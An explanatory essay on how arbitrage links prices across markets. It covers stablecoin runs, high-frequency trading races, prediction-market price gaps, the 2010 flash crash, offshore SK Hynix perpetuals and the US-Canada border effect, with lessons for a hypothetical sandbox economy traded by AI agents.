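European Union law gives every holder of an e-money token, a category that covers stablecoins tied to a single official currency, the right to redeem it at face value at any time. In the model of Ma and colleagues, this right steadies the price but makes runs more likely, unless the reserves are easy to sell. British regulators have proposed requiring redemption by the next business day, with the option to suspend it in an emergency.

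The main American stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, concentrates on reserves. According to *Optimal Control of Reserve Asset Portfolios for Stablecoins* (2025), the law allows only cash, short-term government debt and overnight loans secured by such debt. Issuers still have to decide how much to keep in cash and what to charge for minting and redeeming. USDC's reserves already consist mainly of cash and short-term government securities. In December 2025, nearly 24 percent of USDT's reserves were in corporate bonds, gold, bitcoin, loans and other investments.

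Since 2023 Circle has moved most of its cash to the largest banks, and it lends much of the rest overnight. Liberty Street Economics describes this as exchanging interest-rate risk for the risk that a borrower defaults. USDT and USDC held their pegs on 10 October 2025, and neither appears to have lost its peg in 2026.

### Fixed-rate credits in a sandbox

Suppose the operator of a sandbox economy sells 100 credits for $1.01 and buys them back for $0.99. As long as every trader can use both offers and the operator can pay, 100 credits will be worth between $0.99 and $1.01. If the operator only sells credits, the price of 100 credits still won't exceed $1.01, but it could fall below $0.99.

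A reliable fixed exchange rate for credits links prices inside and outside the sandbox more closely for every good that can cross the boundary, though it does not fix those prices. A GPU hour could still cost 230 credits inside when it costs $2.00 outside. But a trader who imports an hour and sells it can count on turning the credits into dollars, so more traders will be willing to do it.

It also exposes the operator to runs. Suppose agents hold 10 billion credits, worth about $100 million, and the operator has spent $20 million of the money on a data centre. It can redeem roughly the first 8 billion credits, and holders of the last 2 billion may get nothing. In the Terra run, depositors could watch each other's withdrawals on the blockchain, which made the run faster. Agents that monitor the operator's redemptions could probably react within seconds.

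Holding the full amount in cash would remove most of this danger. Redeeming credits in computing time instead of dollars would be riskier. It would still be less risky than paying in LUNA, because a GPU hour that outside customers can use keeps its value to them even if the sandbox fails. Letting agents pay in an existing stablecoin would make credits unnecessary, but it would expose the sandbox to that coin's problems, as happened with Dai.

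The operator also has to be able to pay when agents want to trade. If agents trade all weekend but the operator's dollars are in a bank that opens on Monday, the price of credits could fall on a Saturday even with full reserves. The peg may also fail suddenly. In the simulations in *Who Restores the Peg?* (2026), the half-life of a price gap stayed short while minting and redeeming were cheap and quick, then rose sharply once costs and delays passed a certain level.

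A daily limit on redemptions would slow the transfer of losses across the boundary, as MakerDAO's limit briefly did, but credits could then fall well below $0.99. The operator would have to set the limit in advance or let software adjust it, because a vote that takes effect after 48 hours is too slow even for human traders. It could also let only a few firms redeem. In the model of Ma and colleagues, this makes the price less stable but lowers the risk of runs, which is worthwhile mainly if the operator cannot turn its reserves into dollars quickly and at full value.

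## Index futures and index funds: how fast automated traders close a gap

Traders who redeem stablecoins may wait a day for a bank transfer. Price gaps between the markets for American share indexes close almost as fast as a signal can travel, because software does most of the trading and traders can take a profit without moving anything from one market to the other.

Two heavily traded investments, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund called SPY on exchanges in and around New York, track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The futures contract pays its holder the change in the index up to a set date, while SPY owns the companies' shares. Interest and dividends keep the two prices slightly apart, but their effect changes slowly, so within any one second both prices should move by the same percentage. If the futures price jumps first, a trader can buy SPY, sell futures,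 and close both positions once SPY has caught up. Unlike the Royal Dutch and Shell trade, this trade has an end date, because the futures price must equal the index when the contract expires.

### Gaps that last milliseconds

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found that the median arbitrage opportunity between index futures and index funds lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. They estimated that the trade was worth about $75 million a year.

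According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the futures and fund prices were almost perfectly correlated over a minute, an hour or a day, but the correlation disappeared at intervals of a millisecond. Some loss of correlation is unavoidable because light takes almost 4 milliseconds to travel the roughly 1,150 kilometres between Chicago and New York, and a New York price cannot reflect a jump in Chicago any sooner.

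Faster computers shorten these gaps but don't prevent them. Suppose a firm is offering SPY shares at $400.01 when a jump in the futures price makes them worth $400.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine others try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all ten firms are equally fast, the one making the offer loses 4 cents a share nine times out of ten. If all of them then halve their reaction times, the gap closes sooner, but the firm making the offer is just as likely to lose the same 4 cents. A firm that didn't upgrade would lose almost every race, so they all keep spending on speed. Firms that quote prices recover their expected losses by quoting slightly worse prices to everybody.

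### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data show who won such a race but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. These include orders that arrived just after somebody else had taken the shares, and cancellations that came too late. A race appears in the messages as several firms trying to take or cancel the same quote at almost the same moment, with some succeeding and others failing.

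The study found an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message had arrived first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, and up to 44 percent under the broadest definition of a race. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

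The average race earned the winner only about £2, but the races add up to roughly £1,000 per stock per day. Aquilina and colleagues compare the total to a tax of 0.42 basis points on all trading, which is £4.20 on a trade of £100,000. They calculate that eliminating the races would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by 17 percent. Their worldwide estimate of about $5 billion a year is less certain, because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data from one exchange. Some races also start with public news rather than a price gap between two markets.

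### When settlement takes longer than computing

Bitcoin traders often have to send coins from the cheap exchange to the expensive one before they can sell. Hautsch, Scheuch and Voigt (2018), in *Building Trust Takes Time*, calculate how large a price gap must be to compensate for the risk that the price falls during the transfer. They assume that prices move randomly, so the size of a typical move grows with the square root of the waiting time:

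typical move = typical daily move × √(waiting time in days)

For a coin that typically moves 4 percent in a day, this gives:

| Waiting time | Typical price move |
|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 0.001% |
| 10 minutes | 0.33% |
| 1 hour | 0.82% |
| 1 day | 4% |

A faster computer might take a second off an hour's wait, which hardly changes the risk. To halve the risk, a trader has to cut the wait by three-quarters. In the full model, the no-trade band also widens if traders are more cautious or the length of the wait is harder to predict.

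A 2020 revision of their paper applies the model to 16 exchanges between January 2018 and October 2019. A trader with a fairly ordinary dislike of risk would have ignored price gaps within a band that averaged 1.21 percent. This band contained 84 percent of the observed gaps, or 91 percent with trading costs included. Each additional block that exchanges waited for before accepting a transfer widened the band by about 0.07 percentage points. Settlement delays could explain all the gaps only if traders were far more cautious than most research suggests, so the delays were probably not the only obstacle.

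A trader who keeps money and coins on both exchanges can avoid the wait, as the bots in the Korean bitcoin trade may do. But *Fragmentation, Price Formation, and Cross-Impact in Bitcoin Markets* (Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2021) points out that crypto exchanges don't share collateral. Suppose a trader bets on a rise at one exchange and places an equal bet on a fall at another. If the price rises sharply, the second exchange may close the losing bet before the trader can move the winnings over from the first. The trader therefore needs spare money at both exchanges, however fast its software is.

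### The same bet on Polymarket and Kalshi

Prediction markets involve much longer waits. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a "No" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. The two largest markets are Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trades in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026).

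Slow reactions don't seem to be the main problem. *OpenMarket* (2026), a dataset that pairs Polymarket quotes with prices on the crypto exchange Binance, shows a median lag of 16 to 19 milliseconds, whether the gap between the two markets was small or large. Forecasting models built on the data gained less than fees and spreads would have cost.

But when two platforms offer a bet on the same event, their prices can stay apart for weeks. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms up to August 2025. About 6 percent matched an event on another platform or were closely logically related to one. Even among the most heavily traded of these, prices were typically 2 to 4 percent apart after trading costs.

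Suppose a Yes contract costs 58 cents on one platform and the matching No contract costs 39 cents on another. A trader who buys both pays 97 cents and receives $1 whatever happens, a return of 3.1 percent. Neither platform accepts the other's contracts, so the trader can't combine the two and collect the dollar early. The annual return is about 81 percent if the money is tied up for two weeks, but about 12.5 percent if it is tied up for 90 days.

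Both waits were possible in the 2024 American presidential election. Polymarket's contract depended on which candidate the news networks declared the winner, and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated in January. Before election night, the price gap between them averaged about 3 cents and at times stayed as wide as 7 cents. Gebele and Matthes attribute the gap mainly to locked-up capital and, to a lesser extent, to rules that gave the platforms partly different customers. Because the contracts settled on different events, a trader who held Yes on the declared winner at Kalshi and No at Polymarket would have lost both bets if that candidate had never taken office. Part of the gap may have been compensation for that small risk.

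Fees also create a no-trade band. Kalshi charged none on the election, but *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives its usual fee per contract as 0.07 × p × (1 − p), where p is the price in dollars. The fee is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and 0.63 cents at 90 cents, so a gap must be wider to be worth trading when the outcome is more uncertain.

Specialist trading firms could bring more capital, and a few, including Jump Trading and Susquehanna, have started trading in these markets. *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that most are holding back because of patchy liquidity and legal concerns.

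### What one-way conversion does on Polymarket

Polymarket lets traders convert some sets of contracts into others immediately, but only in one direction. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election. A No on A and a No on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. Polymarket's software will swap them for $1 in cash plus a Yes on C, which pays the same amounts. If the two No contracts cost 70 and 60 cents and a Yes on C sells for 34 cents, a trader can buy both No contracts for $1.30, swap them, and sell the Yes to end up with $1.34, possibly within seconds.

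The software does not make the reverse swap. A buyer who pays 96 cents in total for a Yes on each of the three candidates is certain to receive $1, but only after the election.

In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) looked for both kinds of gap in sample hours from April and May 2026. They found 36 cases where traders could have profited using the conversion Polymarket supports, and 2,098 where they could have profited only with the conversion it lacks. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no conversion, the two kinds of gap were about equally common. The old and new systems differ in other ways, but the same bots can detect both kinds of gap today, so conversion is a much more likely explanation for the current difference than speed.

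In an earlier period, traders made about $1.09 million by converting contracts and only $32,000 by buying complete sets and waiting. Ten addresses made about 75 percent of the conversion profits. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, which is consistent with more bots competing.

Estimates of total arbitrage profits on Polymarket differ more than a hundredfold. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates almost $40 million in the year to April 2025, including $2 million for a single account that made 4,049 trades. For the same year, Gebele and colleagues' method gives $291,424. Saguillo and colleagues combine purchases that one account made up to about an hour apart, so they would count somebody who bought Yes and then bought No after the price had moved, even though that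 person took a risk in between. Gebele and colleagues require a conversion within about ten seconds of the purchases, or a complete set within ten minutes, and they leave out trades between the Yes and No sides of one contract. Gebele and colleagues' figure is closer to pure arbitrage but misses slower trades.

Many gaps are also too small to be worth much. A basketball team that wins by more than five points has also won the game, so a bet that it will win by that much should never cost more than a bet that it will win. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, found 290 violations of this rule in 173 games. Those during play lasted a median of 16 seconds, although the data were collected every four or five seconds and would miss very brief ones. The median return was about 1 percent. In 77 percent of cases, traders could buy an average of only about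 15 pairs of contracts, for a profit of roughly 15 cents.

Finding related contracts takes work too. *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (Shi et al., 2026) identified 1.9 million logical relations among Polymarket contracts and found that price gaps lasted longer when the relation was harder to discover or the trade cost more to carry out. In a simulation, a trader who took every opportunity earned 3.5 percent a week after fees, but competition would prevent any one trader from taking them all.

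### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and execute them together at a single price. In the SPY example, the firm offering shares at $400.01 would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the nine buyers would have to bid against each other, which would push the price towards $400.05. A lead of 5 microseconds would matter only if the news arrived in the last 5 microseconds before an auction, which would happen 0.005 percent of the time.

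A speed bump is a deliberate delay in how an exchange processes messages. If the exchange delays all messages equally, the fastest firm still wins, only slightly later. Some designs therefore delay orders to buy or sell at a quoted price but let firms cancel their quotes immediately. This protects the firms that quote prices, but an offer may disappear while another investor's order is waiting. Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps, and Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators have reached no broad consensus on how to respond.

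Batch auctions have drawbacks too. A trader who buys in an auction and hedges on a continuous exchange could see the price on that exchange move before the auction ends. Traders may also prefer an exchange that executes orders immediately, which makes it risky for one exchange to switch alone. Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep the race going. According to a talk by Budish, summarised by the investment firm a16z crypto, they make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees.

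Neither change would keep prices apart for long. If a sandbox held an auction every tenth of a second, its prices could still follow outside prices closely enough for almost any human purpose. The auctions would reduce the fastest agents' profits, but the operator would need other measures to insulate the sandbox from outside shocks.

### What software can speed up at a sandbox boundary

In the GPU example, an agent could notice the price gap within milliseconds and place both orders almost at once. Software can also work out whether two services with different descriptions are the same. Gebele and Matthes used language models to match contracts across platforms, with a false-positive rate below 2 percent. In one false match, both the software and a human checker missed that two bets on New York's highest temperature relied on different weather stations. Kalshi's used one in Central Park,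 and Polymarket's used one at LaGuardia Airport. Agents that made errors like this would sometimes take large risks they had mistaken for arbitrage.

Software can't shorten an hour of GPU time, the wait for a bank to open, or the operator's waiting period for converting credits to dollars. If cashing out takes a day, an agent that decides in a millisecond instead of a minute completes the trade only 0.07 percent sooner.

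The operator decides how long some of these steps take and could make them almost instant in one direction only, as Polymarket does. If agents could take services out of the sandbox immediately and needed days to bring them in, inside prices would rarely fall far below outside prices but could stay well above them.

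## The flash crash of May 2010: how arbitrageurs carry losses between markets

When arbitrage aligns prices in two markets within milliseconds, a fall in one reaches the other almost at once. In the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the SPY fund in New York each fell about 3 percent in four minutes, then fell further. No news from those minutes explains the fall, and most prices had recovered by 15:08.

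### From one large sale to an empty order book

The US regulators of futures and securities, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account and add their own analysis of trades by more than 15,000 accounts in the E-mini, the main S&P 500 futures contract. In Eastern time, events went as follows:

1. At 14:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its software aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
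2. High-frequency traders were among the first to buy, along with slower dealers and some longer-term investors.
3. Arbitrageurs also bought futures, and at the same time sold SPY or the shares in the index.
4. The high-frequency traders then sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought, and prices fell faster.
5. By 14:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. The exchange paused trading for five seconds.
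6. When trading resumed, futures began to recover, and SPY followed.

The sale was only about 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day. But volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. According to the regulators, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Software that sells in proportion to volume sells faster when such trading raises the volume.

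The number of contracts traders were willing to keep mattered more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The 16 high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 combined, and the slower dealers never held more than 1,500. Most of the rest went to a group that probably included the arbitrageurs, but the data cover only futures and don't show what anyone sold in New York.

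The high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way as on the three previous days. Their holdings stayed within the usual range, which was far too small to absorb a sale of this size.

### Which part of the fall arbitrage transmitted

The selling started in Chicago and the two prices fell by the same percentage, as one would expect if arbitrageurs passed the fall to New York through the trades in step 3. But dealers in New York also watch the futures price and can lower their own prices before anyone sells to them, so the arbitrageurs' sales may account for only part of the 3 percent fall in New York.

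The last part of the fall in futures came mainly from a lack of buyers. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in the 15 seconds before the pause, to a low of 1,056 points according to CME Group. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Menkveld and Yueshen suggesting that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. If so, the breakdown made this part of the fall worse, because sellers in Chicago lost access to buyers in New York.

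The most extreme prices can't have come from arbitrage with the futures market. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 14:40. Many of these trades came after futures had started to rise, when arbitrage would have pushed shares up. Small investors' automatic sell orders had reached a market where many dealers had switched off their software.

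During the five-second pause, traders could enter or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then restarted trading with a single-price auction, much like the batch auctions Budish and colleagues propose. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal. The mutual fund company had sold about 35,000 contracts by 14:45, and it sold the other 40,000 as prices recovered, so the size of its sale mattered less than whether buyers were present. The timing suggests that the pause brought buyers back, though we can't tell from one episode how far prices would have fallen without it. The pause applied only to futures, so it didn't directly help shares, which were still falling.

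### How a loss in one market forces sales in another

On 6 May, arbitrageurs connected two prices for the same thing. Losses can also spread between unrelated assets if the same traders own both. For example, funds that had lost money in Russia sold positions that LTCM also held.

Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own, and its lenders let it hold investments worth up to five times its capital. It owns $25 million of copper and $25 million of coffee. Copper falls 8 percent, so the fund loses $2 million. With $8 million of capital it may hold only $40 million of investments, but it still has $48 million, so it must sell $8 million. If nobody is buying copper, it sells coffee. For a fund that starts at its limit:

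forced sale = loss × (leverage limit − 1)

A fund that borrows nothing has a leverage of 1 and never has to sell for this reason.

If selling $8 million of coffee lowers its price by 2 percent, the fund loses $340,000 on the $17 million it has left and has to sell another $1.36 million. A second trader owns no copper, but has used $2 million of capital to hold $10 million of coffee. That trader loses $200,000 and must sell $800,000, although neither the coffee harvest nor the number of coffee drinkers has changed.

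The fund's second sale is about a sixth of its first, so the selling soon stops. If the first sale had lowered the price by 12 percent, the second would have been $8.2 million, and the selling would have continued until new buyers arrived or the fund had nothing left to sell.

Kyle and Xiong (2001), in *Contagion as a Wealth Effect*, show that this can happen without any limit on borrowing. Their model has two risky assets whose true values are unrelated, and traders who bet that prices will return to normal but take less risk as they become poorer. When the price of an asset they hold falls, the lower price gives them a reason to buy more, but the loss gives them a reason to sell. They usually buy after small losses, which steadies the price, but after large losses they sell both assets, whose prices then fall together and become more volatile.

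Gromb and Vayanos (2002) model borrowing limits in *Equilibrium and Welfare in Markets with Financially Constrained Arbitrageurs*. In their model, only arbitrageurs can trade in both markets, and they must put up separate collateral in each, as traders on crypto exchanges do. If the price gap widens, they may have to close part of the trade, which widens the gap further. Because each arbitrageur ignores how its trades affect the others' collateral, arbitrageurs as a group may take too much or too little risk. A regulator could in principle make everyone better off by changing how much they trade.

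### The losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to trade American shares suffered very large losses within days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, did not have the funds' trading records. They simulated a simple strategy that probably resembled what some of the funds did. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short the ones that did best. For every $1 of capital, the simulated fund owns $4 of shares and has sold another $4 short:

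| Date | Return on capital |
|---|---|
| 7 August | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +23.67% |

After three days the fund would have lost 25 percent. Holding on for a fourth day would have reduced the loss to about 7 percent, but a fund that had to sell on the third day would have missed the recovery. The S&P 500 rose on the first two days, so a general fall in shares doesn't explain the losses.

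Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or a bank's trading desk quickly closed a portfolio similar to those of other funds, possibly to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its trades would have lowered the prices of shares the other funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had sold short, so they lost money on both. Some of those funds then reached their own limits and closed their portfolios too. The rebound supports this explanation, because prices should recover after forced selling but not after bad news about the companies.

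The funds had also become more vulnerable. The strategy's average daily return before borrowing had fallen from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, so a fund needed far more borrowed money to earn what it used to. In a 2011 follow-up with transaction data, Khandani and Lo dated the main wave of selling to 6 August, between the market's opening and about 13:00. They also found signs that dealers began withdrawing on 8 August, and a lack of buyers probably made the losses worse, as in 2010.

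This is good evidence that forced sales can hurt other funds with similar holdings. It is weaker evidence that losses spread from mortgages to shares, because Khandani and Lo could not identify the first seller or its reason for selling.

### Offshore futures on SK Hynix

A market that grew rapidly in 2026 may be forming a new link of this kind. Crypto exchanges outside South Korea, such as Binance and Hyperliquid, offer perpetual futures on SK Hynix, a Korean memory chip maker. These contracts track the share price and never expire. When a contract costs more than the share, traders betting on a rise pay a regular fee to those betting on a fall, which pulls the contract's price back toward the share price. Tiger Research's *2026 Tokenized Stock Market* found that the contracts traded at an average premium of 0.23 percent during Seoul's trading hours, and that gaps shrank by half in about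 40 minutes.

Trading in SK Hynix perpetuals was worth 5 percent of trading in the shares in Korea in June, 31 percent in July and nearly 50 percent in August, according to Tiger Research figures reported in 商傳媒's *專家示警* (2026). 김 (2026), an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, added up trading on eleven exchanges and found higher figures, including 117 percent on 30 July.

Dealers connect the two markets. A dealer who sells a perpetual to someone betting on a rise can buy SK Hynix shares in Seoul as protection. If the customer runs out of collateral and the exchange closes the bet, the dealer no longer needs the shares and sells them. Cho Yoon Sung, an analyst at Tiger Research, worries that such trades could bring offshore price swings to Seoul. Tiger Research's *KRW 307 Trillion Traded Offshore* raises the same possibility, but says the effect on SK Hynix may be limited because more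 of its trading still takes place in Korea. Neither Cho nor the report measures the effect, and 김 describes it as hard to verify.

Dealers hedge only the positions they still hold, so turnover can be high without their needing to buy or sell many shares. In *What Korea's chip crash showed about Hyperliquid's equity markets*, Armani (2026) looked at the 105 largest traders in Hyperliquid's perpetuals on shares and other traditional assets. In July they traded $128 billion and ended the month with a net position of $478 million, or 0.37 percent of the amount traded. Their positions may have been larger during the month.

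Most demand for the SK Hynix contract seems to come from people betting on a rise. At July's rates, holding such a bet for three months cost about 9 percent of its value. Armani attributes this to traders who can't buy shares in Seoul. SK Hynix also has depositary receipts in New York, but these cost about 30 percent more than the shares, because a cap on converting shares into receipts was reached on the first day. If dealers have mostly bought shares as protection, a wave of forced closures offshore would lead them to sell shares in Seoul.

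Offshore prices predict Seoul's. Over 35 trading days, 김 found a correlation of 0.98 between the contract's overnight moves and the change in the share price at the next opening. But American chip shares trade during the Korean night, so the same news may be moving both prices.

The clearest case of transmission so far went from Seoul to the offshore market. On 28 July, somebody traded a single SK Hynix share at the lowest permitted price on Nextrade, a smaller Korean exchange, before the main market opened. Hyperliquid's contract used that price as a reference. The contract fell about 20 percent and recovered within a minute, according to 채 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 이상거래에 하이퍼리퀴드 무기한선물 20% 급락*. The fall forced 960 accounts to close bets worth about $57 million (more than 80 billion won), a sum also reported in Edaily's *SK하이닉스 1주가 부른 800억원대 청산…주식 연계 무기한선물 '허점'* (2026). A rule for valuing collateral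 was enough to transmit the loss without an arbitrageur, as with Binance and USDe in October 2025.

Borrowing makes such moves more dangerous. In October 2026 South Korea warned investors that some offshore contracts allow bets of up to 200 times the customer's money, EconoTimes reported. At 150 times, a move of about 0.66 percent against the customer can wipe out the whole stake. Seoul's emergency trading halts don't apply offshore, and Hyperliquid's SK Hynix contract kept trading through two of them in late July.

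### When arbitrage softens a shock

Arbitrageurs can also make a crash smaller, by finding more buyers. Call a market's depth the value of sales that lowers its price by 1 percent. If arbitrageurs have enough money and crossing costs nothing, a sale in either market lowers both prices by:

fall in percent = value of the sale / (depth of market A + depth of market B)

Suppose somebody sells $4 billion of futures in a market with a depth of $1 billion. These invented figures show how the result depends on the market for shares:

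| Depth of the share market | Fall in futures without arbitrage | Fall in both with arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 4% | 0.8% |
| $1 billion | 4% | 2% |
| $0.1 billion | 4% | 3.6% |

In the first row, arbitrage causes shareholders a small loss and spares owners of futures a much larger one. In the last row, it hurts shareholders almost as much as the original fall would have hurt owners of futures, and hardly helps anybody. A share market can move from the first row to the last within minutes if its dealers stop trading.

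Something like the first two rows may have happened in Seoul in August 2026. Hanwha Investment & Securities (2026) reports that between 18 and 20 August foreigners sold 1.73 trillion won of futures on the KOSPI 200, Korea's main index for futures trading, and 1.25 trillion won of the shares. Korean institutions bought 2.14 trillion won of the futures and sold 2.69 trillion won of the shares, which Hanwha interprets as arbitrage. Individuals bought 2.77 trillion won of the shares. So the institutions probably passed some of the foreigners' futures selling on to individuals in the share market. The futures still fell 5.75 percent on 19 August, then rose 6.49 percent the next day after SK Hynix announced a share buyback.

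An arbitrageur who has bought futures and sold an equal amount of shares loses little when both fall, so an ordinary crash need not force a sale. A forced sale becomes more likely if the gap between the two prices widens, if the arbitrageur must post separate collateral in each market, or if the arbitrageur has also borrowed to hold other assets. The harm from forced selling is then likely to outweigh the benefit of finding more buyers, especially if many traders hold the same positions and are close to their limits. In calmer conditions, the benefit usually outweighs the harm. Gromb and Vayanos extended their model to many markets in 2018 and found that arbitrageurs who trade in several markets spread losses from one market to another but generally make prices less volatile.

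The formula implies that a small sandbox economy linked to a large outside market affects outside prices much less than the outside market affects prices in the sandbox. If the outside market is 99 times as deep, a sale that would have lowered the inside price by 10 percent lowers both prices by only 0.1 percent. An outside sale that would have lowered the outside price by 10 percent lowers both by 9.9 percent. Losses inside could still cause larger losses outside if the firms trading across the boundary had borrowed heavily to hold other investments. The operator can limit how much they borrow inside the sandbox, but it may not know what they owe elsewhere.

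## The same goods in the United States and Canada

Shares and bitcoins move between owners electronically, while shoes and groceries need trucks, warehouses and shops. These all cost money, so the prices of such goods should differ more between distant cities than between neighbouring ones, and they do. But prices in Canada and the United States differ by much more than distance can explain, even though the two countries share a long border and trade almost freely.

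### How wide the border is

Engel and Rogers (1996), in *How Wide Is the Border?*, studied consumer prices in 14 American and 9 Canadian cities from 1978 to 1994. They used price indexes for 14 categories, such as footwear, medical care and food eaten at home. An index tracks changes in a price but not its level, so it can't show whether shoes cost more in Toronto than in Chicago. It can show whether the two prices move together. For each pair of cities, Engel and Rogers converted both indexes to one currency and calculated how much the relative price typically changed over two months. In outline, they then estimated:

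volatility = constant + a × ln(distance) + b × border

"Border" is 1 if the cities are in different countries and 0 otherwise. Distance made relative prices more volatile, but the border had a much larger effect. The study's usually quoted figure is that crossing the border adds as much volatility as adding 75,000 miles between two cities, three times the circumference of the Earth. A draft, *How Wide is the Border?* (Engel and Rogers 1995), gave 2,500 miles as its most conservative estimate.

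The larger figure is really a multiple, not a distance. Because the formula uses the logarithm of distance, crossing the border has the same effect as multiplying the distance by e^(b/a). *A Re-Examination of the Border Effect* (Gorodnichenko and Tesar, 2005) repeats the calculation with a = 1.076 and b = 12.026, which gives a multiple of about 71,000. The paper reports this as 71,438 kilometres, but measuring in miles would give the same number of miles. The multiple is also very sensitive to small errors. If b were 10 percent smaller, it would be about 23,000.

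The volatility itself is easier to interpret. Engel and Rogers (1998), in *Relative Price Volatility*, extended the data to 1997, with Canadian provinces instead of cities, and found these averages across the 14 categories:

| Pair of places | Typical two-month change in relative price |
|---|---|
| Two US cities | 3.29% |
| Two Canadian provinces | 1.68% |
| A US city and a Canadian province | 3.73% |

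### Which country to compare with

Cross-border prices are 1.24 percentage points more volatile than the average of the two domestic figures, but only 0.44 points more volatile than prices within the United States. Gorodnichenko and Tesar object that the original method, which in effect used the average, counts Canada's unusually stable internal prices as part of the border effect. When they allowed for the difference between the two countries, and used whichever country made the border look narrower, the border's estimated width fell from 71,438 kilometres to 47. The published version, *Border Effect or Country Effect?* (Gorodnichenko and Tesar, 2009), concludes that there is no clear benchmark when the two countries' internal prices behave so differently.

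The objection is a good reason to ignore the 75,000 miles, but it doesn't show that the two markets are tightly linked. The 47 kilometres is also really a multiple, so two cities 500 kilometres apart on opposite sides of the border behave as if they were 23,500 kilometres apart, farther than any two places on Earth. The border effect is larger still when compared with prices inside Canada. Gorodnichenko and Tesar still found a very large effect after their correction when they measured the volatility of the price gap instead of its two-month changes. They attribute this to the exchange rate, which moves a lot and takes a long time to return.

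Studies of actual prices avoid some of the problems with indexes. Engel, Rogers and Wang (2003), in *Revisiting the Border*, found that American and Canadian prices differed by more than 7 percent after allowing for distance and city size. Chahrour and Stevens list several later studies of individual products that also found strong segmentation at the border. But the cause is still in dispute, and according to Kang (2025), in *How Much Wider Is the Border Now?*, Chahrour and Stevens put more weight on barriers within each country.

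Kang's undergraduate thesis repeats the original method with data up to 2024. The estimated border width was 22,800 miles for 1978–1997 and 23,500 miles for 1998–2024. The difference is negligible, since a change of only 0.3 percent in b/a would produce it. By this measure, online shopping and cheaper transport have apparently not brought the two countries' prices closer together.

### Tariffs, exchange rates and wholesale costs

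Tariffs explain little of the border effect. After the two countries' free-trade agreement, the effect of the border on volatility fell by about 20 percent, but the effect of distance fell by about as much. According to Kang, Canada's average tariff on American goods was only 0.37 percent in 1993. Engel and Rogers also found that differences in wages didn't help explain the border effect.

The exchange rate probably explains more. Suppose a pair of shoes costs US$100 in Detroit and C$125 across the river in Windsor. The prices are equal when one US dollar buys C$1.25. If the US dollar rises to C$1.30, the shoes in Windsor cost US$96.15, even though neither shop has changed its price. In *Retail Price Differences across U.S. and Canadian Cities During the Interwar Period*, Hajzler and MacGee (2014) found that food prices in the two countries moved further apart when the gold standard ended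 and exchange rates began to float.

To test whether the exchange rate fully explained the border's effect, Engel and Rogers removed it from their data. For example, they compared the price of food relative to all consumer prices in Ontario with the same ratio in New York. The border still mattered in every category. They suggest that companies distribute and advertise their products country by country, which keeps the markets separate even when exchange rates are stable.

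In *International Prices, Costs and Mark-up differences*, Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2011) studied what a grocery chain with stores in both countries charged for individual products and what it paid wholesalers for them. At the border, the median jump was 24 percent in prices and 21 percent in wholesale costs. So the gap in the chain's prices came mostly from a difference in its own costs, rather than from charging whatever each country's shoppers would pay.

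This makes the gap harder to explain, because the chain was ideally placed to buy on the cheaper side and truck the goods across. Suppliers may have refused to sell to it on those terms, or packaging rules may have prevented it. Its stores responded to cost changes at neighbouring stores in their own country but not at stores just over the border, which is stronger evidence that the markets were separate than the price gap alone.

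### One currency or a fixed exchange rate

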